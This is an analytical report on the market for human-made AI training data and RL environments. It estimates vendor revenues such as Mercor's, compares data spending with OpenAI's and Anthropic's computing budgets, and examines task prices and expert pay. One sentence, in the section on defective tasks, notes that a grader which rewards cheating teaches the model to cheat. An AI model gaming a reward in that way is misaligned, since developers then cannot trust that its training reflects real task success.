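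The first half of 2026 is harder to reconstruct. Mercor's revenue of $614 million over those six months is an average of $102 million a month, or about $1.2 billion a year. The $2 billion run rate for June means that Mercor sold $167 million that month. The other five months must then have brought in $447 million, a run rate of only about $1.1 billion.

Foody says the run rate doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. If monthly sales had grown steadily from $83 million in February to $167 million in June, they would total $607 million over those five months. That leaves $7 million for January, although Sacra's estimate implies that Mercor sold about $63 million in December.

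So either growth wasn't steady or the doubling took less than four months. Sales may have stalled in spring and jumped in June. A stall is plausible because Mercor had a security breach in late March and Meta suspended its work with the company afterwards. Or sales may have stayed at December's level through February and then doubled between March and June, which adds up to almost exactly $614 million. The public figures fit both versions. Either way, treating June's run rate as the pace of the whole half-year would overstate Mercor's sales by more than 60%.

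Mercor's sales kept growing after June, though. Foody says the company had gross sales of $250 million in its latest month, presumably October, which gives the run rate of $3 billion. That is already above the $2.8 billion the company had told investors to expect by the end of the year, according to 茄子. If monthly sales rose evenly from June to October and then stay level, Mercor will sell about $2 billion in 2026. This is five and a half times its 2025 revenue but a third below the $3 billion run rate.

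Some of Foody's claims are imprecise. He also says that Mercor grew from $1 million to $3 billion in 27 months, which would put the $1 million in about July 2024. But Sacra says Mercor had reached $1 million by the end of 2023, and Contrary Research reports a run rate in the tens of millions by September 2024. Perhaps he is counting only the AI training business.

### What Mercor keeps, and what it expects to keep

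Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. Another company figure, reported by Outlook Business, is that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day. That comes to $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of the $2 billion run rate, if it pays this much every day, and $1.04 billion, or 52%, if it does so only on working days. Two-thirds falls within this rough range, so it is plausible.

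At a margin of 33%, a run rate of $3 billion leaves Mercor with about $1 billion a year and passes roughly $2 billion on, mostly to contractors. Handshake and micro1 divide their revenue in much the same way. (Inc. Russia writes that micro1 keeps 60–70% of its gross revenue, but its own net figure of $150–200 million out of $500 million means that micro1 pays out that share.)

Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors are nearly all of its direct costs, their share of revenue would fall from 67% to 54% in 2027 and 44% in 2030. The transition reading predicts this pattern for the human share of cost, although Mercor's chief executive argues that demand for human knowledge will keep growing.

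The forecast is still weak evidence, because Mercor made it for investors, who like high margins, and because margins can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. A vendor might charge more for the same expert, or sell one dataset to several customers. Inc. Russia puts the gross margin on micro1's ready-made data at 80–90%, because some of it is sold to more than one buyer. Contractors' total pay can also grow while their share of revenue falls. If Mercor's margin rises from 33% to 46%, their total pay grows as long as revenue grows by more than 24%.

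### Revenue that moved from Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped buying from Scale. Contrary Research reports that Adarsh Hiremath, a co-founder of Mercor, said it is rare for a start-up that "your biggest competitor gets torpedoed overnight".

When a developer moves a $50 million contract from Scale to Mercor, Mercor's revenue grows but the market doesn't. Anyone who judges the market by its fastest-growing vendor will therefore overestimate its growth. Mercor's run rate rose by about $350 million between March and September 2025. If 40% of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million had moved to Mercor, that would explain the whole increase. The share that moved was probably smaller, since some of the growth came before the deal and other vendors also won customers from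 Scale. SiliconANGLE suggests only that the deal may explain part of Mercor's growth.

The growth since then is too large for this explanation. Mercor's run rate has risen by about another $2.5 billion since September 2025, nearly three times Scale's total sales in 2024. Micro1 added nearly $400 million to its run rate between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of this has to be new spending, unless Surge has lost much of its business or developers have closed large in-house data operations.

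Handshake's growth is less clear. In April 2026 its chief executive, Garrett Lord, said the AI business had a run rate of nearly $1 billion, and at the end of August he said it had about $1 billion in revenue. He may have been repeating an old round number, or sales may have been flat for four months while Mercor's were rising quickly. He also said he could already see $2 billion coming. 虎嗅网 cites a Sacra estimate of about $950 million gross for April, so at least the April figure seems sound.

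Customers can leave Mercor as well. Meta stopped buying some work from Mercor in spring 2026. If it still needed that work, it presumably paid another vendor or its own staff to do it, in which case Mercor's revenue fell without any fall in demand for data.

### The environment start-ups

No specialised environment start-up seems to have a publicly reported revenue figure, so their combined sales have to be estimated from Kourabi and Patel's count of more than 35 firms, most of them very small. If 35 firms sold an average of $5 million each in 2026, their total would be about $0.2 billion. At $25 million each, it would be about $0.9 billion. Both averages are guesses. A firm of 15 people could plausibly sell $5 million of tasks, while selling $25 million would take one or two very large contracts.

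Contrary Research mentions a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in 2026. The discussions don't show that Anthropic spent that much, but if it did, the start-ups probably couldn't have supplied all the environments, and a good part of the money would have gone to the large vendors or to Anthropic's own teams.

Large vendors are also buying small ones. In February 2026, Mercor bought Sepal AI, which built environments and managed complicated data projects. On 9 July, it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments. Handshake bought Cleanlab, a purchase that 虎嗅网 links to Handshake's work on environments and evaluation. Deeptune's sales now count as Mercor's, so some of Mercor's growth since July may be acquired revenue. The amount is probably small compared with an increase of $83 million a month.

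Mercor earns its money from human experts, so it may have bought Deeptune as protection in case training environments replace some of their work. According to 茄子, some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in certain areas, though Mercor maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in high-stakes fields such as law.

### Spending that vendors' revenue leaves out

The largest gap is the work that developers do themselves. When OpenAI or Anthropic has its own engineers build a copy of a spreadsheet program, it spends money on salaries and computing that no vendor's revenue includes. Nobody has published a total for this work. If developers hired more experts of their own, vendors' sales might fall even as total spending on data rose.

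Private contracts also leave gaps in the sales figures. Vendors that raise money show their revenue to investors, and the figures often leak. Surge AI had never taken outside investment when Contrary Research described it, which may be why the latest revenue figure for Surge, the largest vendor at the time, is from 2024. Deals between AI developers and software companies such as Shopify and Stripe are similarly private.

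Developers can also buy raw data directly from its owners. When the airline Spirit went bankrupt, micro1 offered $12.5 million for its operating data and Google offered $10 million, according to Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1*. A purchase by Google would not have appeared in any data vendor's revenue.

China's vendors are missing from the table too. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that one of them reached that valuation with only $30 million in orders. Orders aren't yet revenue, and if other Chinese vendors are similar in size, leaving them out barely changes a total in the billions.

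### Money that appears twice, or has little to do with training

Vendors also hire each other, so adding up their revenues can count the same money twice. Ámbito reports that micro1 started as a recruitment company and moved into data after a labelling firm asked it to find hundreds of engineers. Suppose a developer pays that labelling firm $10 million and the firm pays micro1 $4 million to supply the engineers. The two companies' gross revenues add up to $14 million, but the developer has spent only $10 million. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. It probably matters less among the largest vendors, which recruit most of their own experts. Lord says that 89% of the experts on Handshake's AI projects in one recent month came from its own network.

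Some of the revenue in the table isn't for training material. Invisible also runs business processes for its clients, and Turing started by placing software developers with companies. Around 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers that don't make foundation models.

Gross revenue may also become a poorer guide to human work. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that micro1 will spend $1 billion over 12 months to buy data from companies. That is as much as Sacra's estimate of its annual run rate in October. If micro1 pays $100 million for a set of company records and sells access to two developers for $75 million each, its gross revenue rises by $150 million, but its contractors may earn almost nothing from the sale. An analyst who assumed the usual payout of two-thirds would estimate that the contractors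 earned $100 million.

### A range for the whole market

A cautious estimate has to combine recent figures for three vendors with old ones for four others. The table below shows vendors' likely sales during 2026 and, separately, their run rate in October, both in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue in 2026, low | Revenue in 2026, high | October run rate, low | October run rate, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
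| Mercor | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Handshake (AI only) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| micro1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Surge, Scale, Turing and Invisible | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Environment start-ups | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Allowance for double counting | −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4.2** | **10.0** | **5.4** | **11.9** |

For Mercor, the low figure assumes that monthly sales stayed at June's level until they jumped in October, and the high figure assumes that they grew steadily through December. For Handshake, the low figure assumes that the run rate stayed at $1 billion from April, and the high figure assumes that it had reached Lord's $2 billion by October. For Micro1, the low figure assumes that the run rate stayed at $500 million after August, and the high figure assumes that it had doubled by October, as Sacra estimates.

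The latest reported sales of Surge, Scale, Turing and Invisible total about $2.5 billion. The low case halves this and the high case doubles it. Scale's sales could have fallen sharply because it lost two of its largest customers, but Surge was among the vendors that gained from those losses. The calculation also treats the reported figures as gross. If Surge's $1.2 billion was net, its customers paid considerably more. The allowance for double counting is 10% in the low case and zero in the high case, based only on the lack of any sign that subcontracting is a large part of the business.

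Vendors will probably sell between $4 billion and $10 billion of human data and environments in 2026, before paying their contractors. If they all pay out 60–70%, as Mercor does, contractors will earn between $2.5 billion and $7 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the width of the sales range comes from the four vendors without recent figures. A reliable sales figure for Surge would narrow the range more than further detail about Mercor.

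A published industry estimate falls inside the range, but only weakly supports it. Contrary Research cites a value of about $3.8 billion for the data-labelling industry in 2024 and a forecast of 28.4% growth a year, which would give about $6.2 billion in 2026. Contrary doesn't explain what the estimate covers. It is about 50% above the combined sales of the four older vendors, so it may include labelling unrelated to language models.

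Those older vendors' $2.5 billion is a reasonable starting point for 2024, when Mercor and micro1 were still tiny and Handshake hadn't entered the business. Reaching between $4.2 billion and $10 billion two years later would require growth of roughly 30% to 100% a year. The true rate could be a little lower, since the 2024 total leaves out small vendors. Mercor grew more than fivefold in a single year, far faster than even the top of that range.

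## How the spending compares with computing budgets

Vendors will probably sell between $4 billion and $10 billion of human data and environments in 2026, and their customers spend far more on computing. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets have become public in enough detail for a comparison. Both seem to spend around 10 cents on data for every dollar they spend on computing for training and research. OpenAI's figure has probably fallen since 2024, and under its latest computing forecast it would be about 4 or 5 cents in 2030.

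The data figures in these ratios are less reliable than some of the computing figures, which come from audited accounts or a stock-market filing. The data figures are forecasts and reports of internal discussions, not records of what either company paid.

### Two OpenAI forecasts

Reporters have obtained two forecasts OpenAI made of its data costs. One has the costs falling from $500 million to $200 million a year by the end of the decade, and the other has them rising from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. Whether OpenAI came to expect more spending on data or less depends on which forecast it made first.

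Some coverage gets the order of events wrong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* presents the falling forecast as new and treats $500 million as the current year's cost, although it mentions Nvidia's revenue for 2025. The same predicted loss was circulating again in January 2026, when Busby (2026) wrote about it in *OpenAI could face $14 billion in losses by 2026*.

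But the forecast dates from 2024. Weinberg (2024) reported on the documents for The Information on 9 October 2024, in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. PC Gamer's other numbers match those The Decoder took from that report, including $340 million of cash used in half a year, which The Decoder dates to the first half of 2024. PC Gamer also gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as about $4 billion, but that was the estimate for 2024. The company took in $13 billion in 2025.

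The Information reported the rising forecast in September 2025. OpenAI seems to have raised its forecast for the end of the decade to 40 times its earlier size within about a year.

The two forecasts may not cover the same costs, though. The Decoder connects the earlier one with outside sources of data and mentions OpenAI's licensing deals with media companies, but doesn't define the category. The later one comes from reporting on how developers teach models to use office software such as Salesforce, so it presumably includes training environments and pay for the experts who write tasks. If the earlier forecast covered only licences for existing text, that cost could fall while OpenAI's spending on human data, counted separately, grew quickly.

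Reports from 2024 group the costs differently. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* gives a single sum of $3 billion for training models and data that year. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* lists $3 billion for training and another $500 million for data. OpenAI expected its personnel costs to rise from $700 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, and it may have wanted some of the new employees to do work it had previously bought.

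If the categories are roughly the same, the revision is some evidence for the persistent-scarcity reading. PC Gamer guesses that the falling forecast reflected a move to training on AI-generated data. Whatever the reason, OpenAI badly underestimated how much data it would want to buy, even though it knew more about its own methods than any outsider.

This point is modest because the earlier forecast came at an unusual moment. According to *4 Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* (Kantrowitz, 2024), OpenAI sent the forecast to investors for a funding round that closed in early October 2024. OpenAI had released o1 only weeks before, and Barber and Denain trace the wave of reinforcement learning for capabilities to that model. Whoever wrote the forecast may not have planned for environments at all. A new training method can create demand for new material, but that demand doesn't show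 how long people will be needed to make it.

### OpenAI's ratio from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI spent 17 cents on data for every dollar it spent on training in 2024, according to TheWrap's figures. If the $3 billion reported for training already includes the data, computing cost $2.5 billion and the ratio was 20 cents. The ratio could also have been lower than 17 cents, because the $3 billion may leave out computing for research, such as testing new methods on small models. OpenAI's plan for 2026, as The Decoder describes it, had $10 billion for training and a separate $5 billion for research. If the proportion was the same in 2024, training and research together cost $4.5 billion and the ratio was 11 cents. Microsoft also seems to have covered some of the computing with credits, which makes the true cost harder to establish.

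The computing figure for 2025 is much more reliable. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. The Financial Times confirmed them, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development that year, which Zitron believes was mostly the cost of training. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. That implies about $9.5 billion for 2025, which is fairly close to Zitron's figure.

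The forecast of $1 billion for data is 9 cents per dollar of the $10.6 billion for research computing. There is no separate data figure for 2026, but growth from $1 billion to $8 billion in five years is about 52% a year. If growth is steady, data spending would be $1.5 billion in 2026, or 8 cents per dollar of research computing.

| Developer and period | Data | Computing for training and research | Data per dollar of computing |
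|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $0.5B, projection | $2.5–4.5B, projection and estimate | 11–20 cents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1B, forecast | $10.6B, audited payments to Microsoft | 9 cents |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $1.5B, from assumed steady growth | $19B, projection | 8 cents |
| OpenAI, 2030 | $8B, forecast | $170–210B, derived from a forecast total | 4–5 cents |
| Anthropic, July 2025 to June 2026 | $1B, discussed for environments only | $8.6B, partly estimated | 12 cents |

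The audited totals for research and development, which include salaries, support the fall from 2024 to 2025. They grew 146%, from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. If the two reported figures for data costs are comparable, those costs doubled, and data's share of research and development fell from 6.4% to 5.2%. That change is small given how rough the numbers are, and data spending of $1.25 billion in 2025 would have cancelled it.

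At least the data figures are plausible next to vendors' sales. An OpenAI budget of $1.5 billion would account for 15% to 36% of vendors' total sales in 2026, a reasonable share for one of the largest buyers. Very little of it would go to simple website copies. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them at about $20,000 each, and even 900 would cost only $18 million.

### Whether the ratio keeps falling

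OpenAI's forecasts of its computing costs have changed even more than its forecasts of data costs. In a later forecast, the company expects to spend $665 billion on running and training its models through 2030, as Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. (The Decoder calls this "cash burn", but it is spending before income is subtracted.) Training accounts for nearly $440 billion of it, according to The Decoder.

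If that $440 billion total covers the five years from 2026, and training costs start at the $19 billion in Barber and Denain's projection, they must grow by about 82% a year, reaching roughly $210 billion in 2030. Spending on data, growing at 52% a year, would fall relative to training costs, from 8 cents per dollar to 4.

The starting point may be too low, since OpenAI has raised its forecasts. If training spending is $32 billion in 2026, it has to grow by only 52% a year, the same rate as data spending. The ratio then drops to about 5 cents in 2026 and stays level afterward. On either path, spending on data per dollar of computing in 2030 is about half what it was in 2025.

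This calculation combines an old data forecast with a newer computing forecast, and using an older computing forecast reverses the result. In September 2025, the same month as the $8 billion data forecast, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $16.6 billion in 2025 for research and serving customers. If its computing costs started there and totalled $150 billion over the six years, they would grow by 16% a year, and data spending would rise from 6 cents per dollar of all computing to 23 cents.

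Read together in September 2025, the two forecasts therefore suggested that data was taking a growing share of the budget, but there are two reasons to doubt this. Fortune mentions the cost of developing models separately, so the $150 billion may leave out much of the computing for training. The forecast was also for "more than" $150 billion, and OpenAI's later plans greatly exceeded that amount.

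The more serious uncertainty is that OpenAI may have raised its data forecast too, though no newer one seems to be public. The later computing total is more than four times the earlier one. If OpenAI raised its data plans in proportion, it would now expect to spend about $35 billion on data in 2030, and the revision would not have lowered the ratio of data spending to computing spending. Computing plans could also shrink again. OpenAI once said it had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over the coming years, but in early 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

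The ratio of data spending to computing spending has probably fallen from 2024 to 2026, and it is more likely to fall than rise in the years up to 2030. This is slight evidence against the persistent-scarcity reading, which predicts that data's share will rise if data and computing are poor substitutes.

Data could still be scarce despite the falling share if vendors can't expand quickly enough. Barber and Denain found some evidence of this. One founder told them that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was limiting the company's revenue.

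Barber and Denain expect developers to spend far more on computing than on environments, yet they call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. They think a developer without enough good tasks risks wasting much of the computing it uses for reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's plans and its stock-market filing

The report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments also dates from September 2025 and concerned the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, lists computing costs of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The Tom's Hardware breakdown has no entry for data, annotation or environments,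 so it doesn't show whether Anthropic spent the $1 billion.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. Both figures are approximate because Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. If spending grew at a steady rate, it was about $2.7 billion in the second half of 2025, which gives about $8.6 billion for the year to June 2026.

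An environment budget of $1 billion would equal 12 cents for every dollar spent on that computing. The true ratio for environments was probably lower, because the year Anthropic was discussing began a little later, when its computing costs were higher. Including its other purchases of human data would raise the ratio. The result is close to OpenAI's, which is mildly reassuring, but one figure comes from a forecast and the other from a discussion, and both could easily be wrong in the same direction.

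Anthropic's spending on computing for training and research grew almost fivefold in a year. Data vendors' total sales have grown by between 30% and 100% a year since 2024. If Anthropic's data purchases had doubled, matching the top of that range, the ratio of its data spending to its computing spending would have fallen by about 60%. To keep that ratio constant, Anthropic would have needed to increase its data purchases about as fast as Mercor, a vendor with exceptional growth, increased its sales.

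Developers also buy computing and data on different timescales, so the ratio in a single year is hard to interpret. Anthropic told investors that it arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Environment contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, according to Barber and Denain. The computing that Anthropic paid for in early 2026 therefore reflects what it expected in late 2024 or early 2025, while its spending on data can respond to what its researchers learned the month before. Anthropic can't adjust both at once, although the spending-share formula assumes that a developer can.

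Anthropic's existing contracts suggest that its computing will grow much further. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. If two-thirds of that went to research, as in early 2026, Anthropic would have to spend nearly $7 billion a year on data to maintain a ratio of 10 cents per dollar of research computing. That is in the middle of the estimated range for all data vendors' combined sales in 2026.

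The filing also suggests that computing may be the scarcer input. Anthropic says it is consistently short of computing and cannot meet customer demand. Because research uses the same chips, every hour of training costs the company sales as well as the price of the computing. An extra unit of computing may therefore be worth considerably more to Anthropic than it pays for it. The company could also be short of good training tasks, in which case its spending would understate how much it wants of both.

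### Could data cost as much as computing?

OpenAI forecasts spending $8 billion on data in 2030, when its training costs may be around $200 billion. Its earlier forecast was even lower. Some people expect spending on data to catch up with spending on computing. For OpenAI to reach that point in 2030, its data costs would have to nearly triple every year from 2025, reaching 20 to 50 times what all vendors will sell in 2026.

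OpenAI's accounts also show that it spent less on data than on computing in 2025. Of the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The remaining $8.59 billion had to cover salaries, shares for employees and any other suppliers of computing, as well as data. Even if OpenAI had spent all of it on data, that would have been only 81 cents for every dollar that went to Microsoft.

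Anthropic's finances imply a similar limit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Roughly $5.5 billion of this went to serving customers, fees to partners and marketing, which leaves about $11.4 billion for research, development and administration. At least $5.93 billion of that was computing. Data therefore cost at most the remaining $5.5 billion, or 93 cents per dollar of computing, and that sum also had to cover researchers' pay.

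Vendors' sales give a tighter limit. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026, plus twice Anthropic's figure for the first half of the year, comes to about $31 billion. If those two companies bought everything that vendors sell, they would spend between 14 and 32 cents on data for each dollar of research computing. Google, Meta and others also buy data, so the average across all developers must be lower. This estimate leaves out data that developers make themselves, and a founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house.

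It is more plausible that data spending equals computing spending if only reinforcement learning is counted. Research computing budgets also cover pre-training and experiments that never lead to a product, and neither uses many purchased tasks. If OpenAI used a tenth of its $10.6 billion in research computing in 2025 for reinforcement learning on such tasks, its data budget would have roughly matched that tenth. The real fraction isn't public. But Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, and some tasks cost nearly as much to buy.

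## What tasks, environments and expert hours cost

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed said that in early 2026 most reinforcement learning tasks cost developers $200 to $2,000 each. One founder thought a price of $20,000 was possible but rare, and interviewees mentioned prices that high only for especially complex software engineering tasks. A researcher at a smaller developer had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy 200 to 2,000 tasks.

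No newer price per task seems to be public. Nearly all the evidence from late 2026 concerns the hourly rates vendors pay experts, which can change differently from the prices developers pay for finished tasks.

### Environments and exclusive deals

A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000 in January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, though only one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave that figure. In an undated post, *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg puts the price of copies of Linear and Salesforce at hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions.

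Because one copy can support hundreds of tasks, the cost per task is much smaller. Spread over 300 tasks, a $20,000 website adds about $67 to each, and a $300,000 product adds $1,000. Developers can reuse the copy for later models, which lowers the cost further. The cheap website may still be a bad purchase, since a researcher at one developer complained of many buggy, AI-written websites that are useless for training.

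Low prices don't necessarily mean low production costs. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic encourages many vendors to compete so that some environments become interchangeable and cheaper. They add that an active market attracts investors, whose money can subsidise the vendors. If a start-up spends $30,000 building a website and sells it for $20,000 to win Anthropic as a customer, it has lowered the price without automating any of the work.

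Exclusivity makes an even larger difference. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a developer pays four to five times as much if the vendor agrees not to sell the same material to anyone else. A task that costs $400 on shared terms would cost $1,600 to $2,000 on exclusive terms, a difference that spans most of the usual price range. Barber and Denain don't specify whether that range refers to shared or exclusive terms. If developers switched from exclusive to shared purchases, the average price could fall by 75% or more while the work stayed the same.

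The premium for exclusivity makes sense for the vendors, most of which have no more than three customers. Selling a $400 task to three customers brings in $1,200, less than a single exclusive sale.

In summer 2026, data vendors were paying heating and air-conditioning companies $150,000 for data to use as raw material, The Information reported. A developer could pay more than that for anything made from the data, or less if several developers share it.

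### Why a cheap task can be the expensive one

The purchase price is only part of what a task costs, because the developer also pays for the computing that the model uses to attempt it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this second cost for Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments. They expected one attempt at a task to produce about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) by August 2026. They priced these at $15 per million, xAI's charge to customers for output from its model Grok 4. A training run makes 64 attempts at each task, and they assumed that developers use the task in five runs:

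$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = 2{,}400$$

Each attempt would cost $7.50, each run $480, and the task $2,400 over its lifetime. The $2,400 was a forecast for a year ahead, though Barber and Denain cite it as if it were a current cost. Attempts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives a lifetime cost of $480 per task, so Erdil and colleagues thought spending much less than $500 on a task was inefficient at the time.

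Their argument is that a developer wastes this computing if the task is bad. Suppose a task costs $P$ to buy and $C$ in computing, and a fraction $d$ of tasks are defective, perhaps because the grader rejects correct answers. The cost per usable task is

$$\frac{P + C}{1 - d}$$

If each task uses $2,400 of computing, $500 tasks with a 30% defect rate cost (500 + 2,400)/0.7, or about $4,140 per usable task. $1,000 tasks with a 5% defect rate cost (1,000 + 2,400)/0.95, or about $3,580, which is 14% less despite the doubled purchase price. The developer could pay up to about $1,540 for each of the more reliable tasks without spending more per usable task.

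The result depends on the amount of computing:

| Computing per task | $500 task, 30% defective | $1,000 task, 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $860 | $1,160 |
| $480 | $1,400 | $1,560 |
| $900 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,400 | $4,140 | $3,580 |

The cheap task is the better purchase until a developer spends more than $900 on computing per task, when the reliable one becomes the better purchase. If developers' spending rose above that level during 2026, task prices could have risen because buyers wanted fewer defects, even if experts were no harder to find.

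The example probably overstates the waste, because it assumes the developer uses all the computing before noticing a defect. A short trial with a few attempts would catch some broken graders. But the formula understates the damage from a grader that rewards cheating, because the model learns to cheat.

The $2,400 figure is also very uncertain. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that computing for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, though a reader replied that this was far too low. Erdil and colleagues' estimate is higher mainly because they assume $7.50 per attempt, while the post assumes between 10 cents and $1. Their total of 320 attempts is well within the post's range of 100 to 1,000.

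Customers pay $15 per million tokens, which includes any profit. Using that price makes sense for a developer so short of chips that training reduces its sales, as Anthropic seems to be, but a developer with spare chips would pay only the cost of running them. Falling costs are another reason to expect less than $2,400. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

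But the estimate by Erdil and colleagues also leaves out rereading, because it counts an agent's transcript only once. An agent that works in 50 steps may read the earlier part of its transcript again at each step. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) summarises research that found that AI agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models use to answer ordinary coding questions, and that most of the cost comes from what the agents read.

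The computing cost could plausibly range from under $100 for a short task to several thousand dollars for a long one. Buying cheap tasks is therefore a false economy mainly when the tasks are long, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected long tasks to become more common.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. About six months later, the top of the usual range was still $2,000. They had a commercial reason to predict high prices, but their arithmetic is sound regardless.

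### Hourly pay

Average expert pay seems to have risen during 2026. Mercor's website listed an average of $86 an hour in January, according to Angelo (2026), *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. By September it listed $111, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The article also reports Foody's figure of about $125.

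Average hourly pay rose 29% in eight months, from $86 to $111, but this could have happened without anyone getting a raise. For example, if experts earn $120 an hour and generalists earn $20, the average rises from $86 to $111 when the experts' share of the hours rises from 66% to 91%.

Mercor's daily payments to contractors rose from about $2 million to over $4 million in the same period. Dividing by average hourly pay gives about 23,000 hours a day in January and 36,000 in September, an increase of 55%. So roughly two-thirds of the growth in payments came from more hours and one-third from higher average pay (measured in logarithms). The company figures are rounded and may not all describe the same month, but only a large error would make higher pay the main cause.

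Comparing rates within a profession removes some of the effect of the changing mix. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from January 2026, gives rates for several kinds of Mercor contractor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports October figures that Bloomberg collected from recruiters' advertisements. Mercor's listing *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)* gives a rate for specialists in running businesses.

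| Work | Date | Advertised hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | January 2026 | up to $250 | Mint |
| Medicine | September 2026 | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance | January 2026 | up to $150 | Angelo |
| Finance | September 2026 | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Law | September 2026 | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Law | October 2026 | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Physics of condensed matter | October 2026 | $170 | PYMNTS |
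| Software engineering | October 2026 | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Business operations | September 2026 | $90–120 | Mercor |
| Video captioning | January 2026 | up to $45 | Mint |
| Simple tasks, all companies | September 2026 | $12–25 | Dagens PS |

The top rate for doctors didn't change between January and September, and the top rate for finance rose by 20%. The jump for lawyers from $150 to $400 is less meaningful because the $400 is for civil rights attorneys and may come from a different recruiter, while the $150 is the top of Mercor's general range. An Italian lawyer who works for Mercor said his legal projects start at around $80.

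Some reported rates are higher than $400 an hour, such as the one in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Rates like that attract attention because they are unusual, and they are a poor guide to what most of the work pays.

Hourly pay and task prices are at least consistent with each other. If a vendor pays experts $111 an hour and passes on two-thirds of a task's price to them, as Mercor does with its revenue, a $200 task covers a little over an hour of expert time. A $2,000 task covers 12 hours, and a $20,000 task covers 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. Those hours have to include checking the grader and working on any drafts the vendor throws away.

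### Pay cuts for similar work

Pay has fallen for some less specialised work. In November 2025, Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and then offered the workers places on another project, Nova. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Musen paid $21 an hour and Nova paid $16. Futurism describes the two projects as extremely similar.

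This 24% cut is the cleanest public comparison of pay for similar work, because the vendor and workers were the same and the tasks were nearly identical. But it doesn't show that AI had become able to do the work. Mercor told workers only that the project's scope had changed. It may also have guessed that thousands of people who had lost their contracts just before the holidays would accept less.

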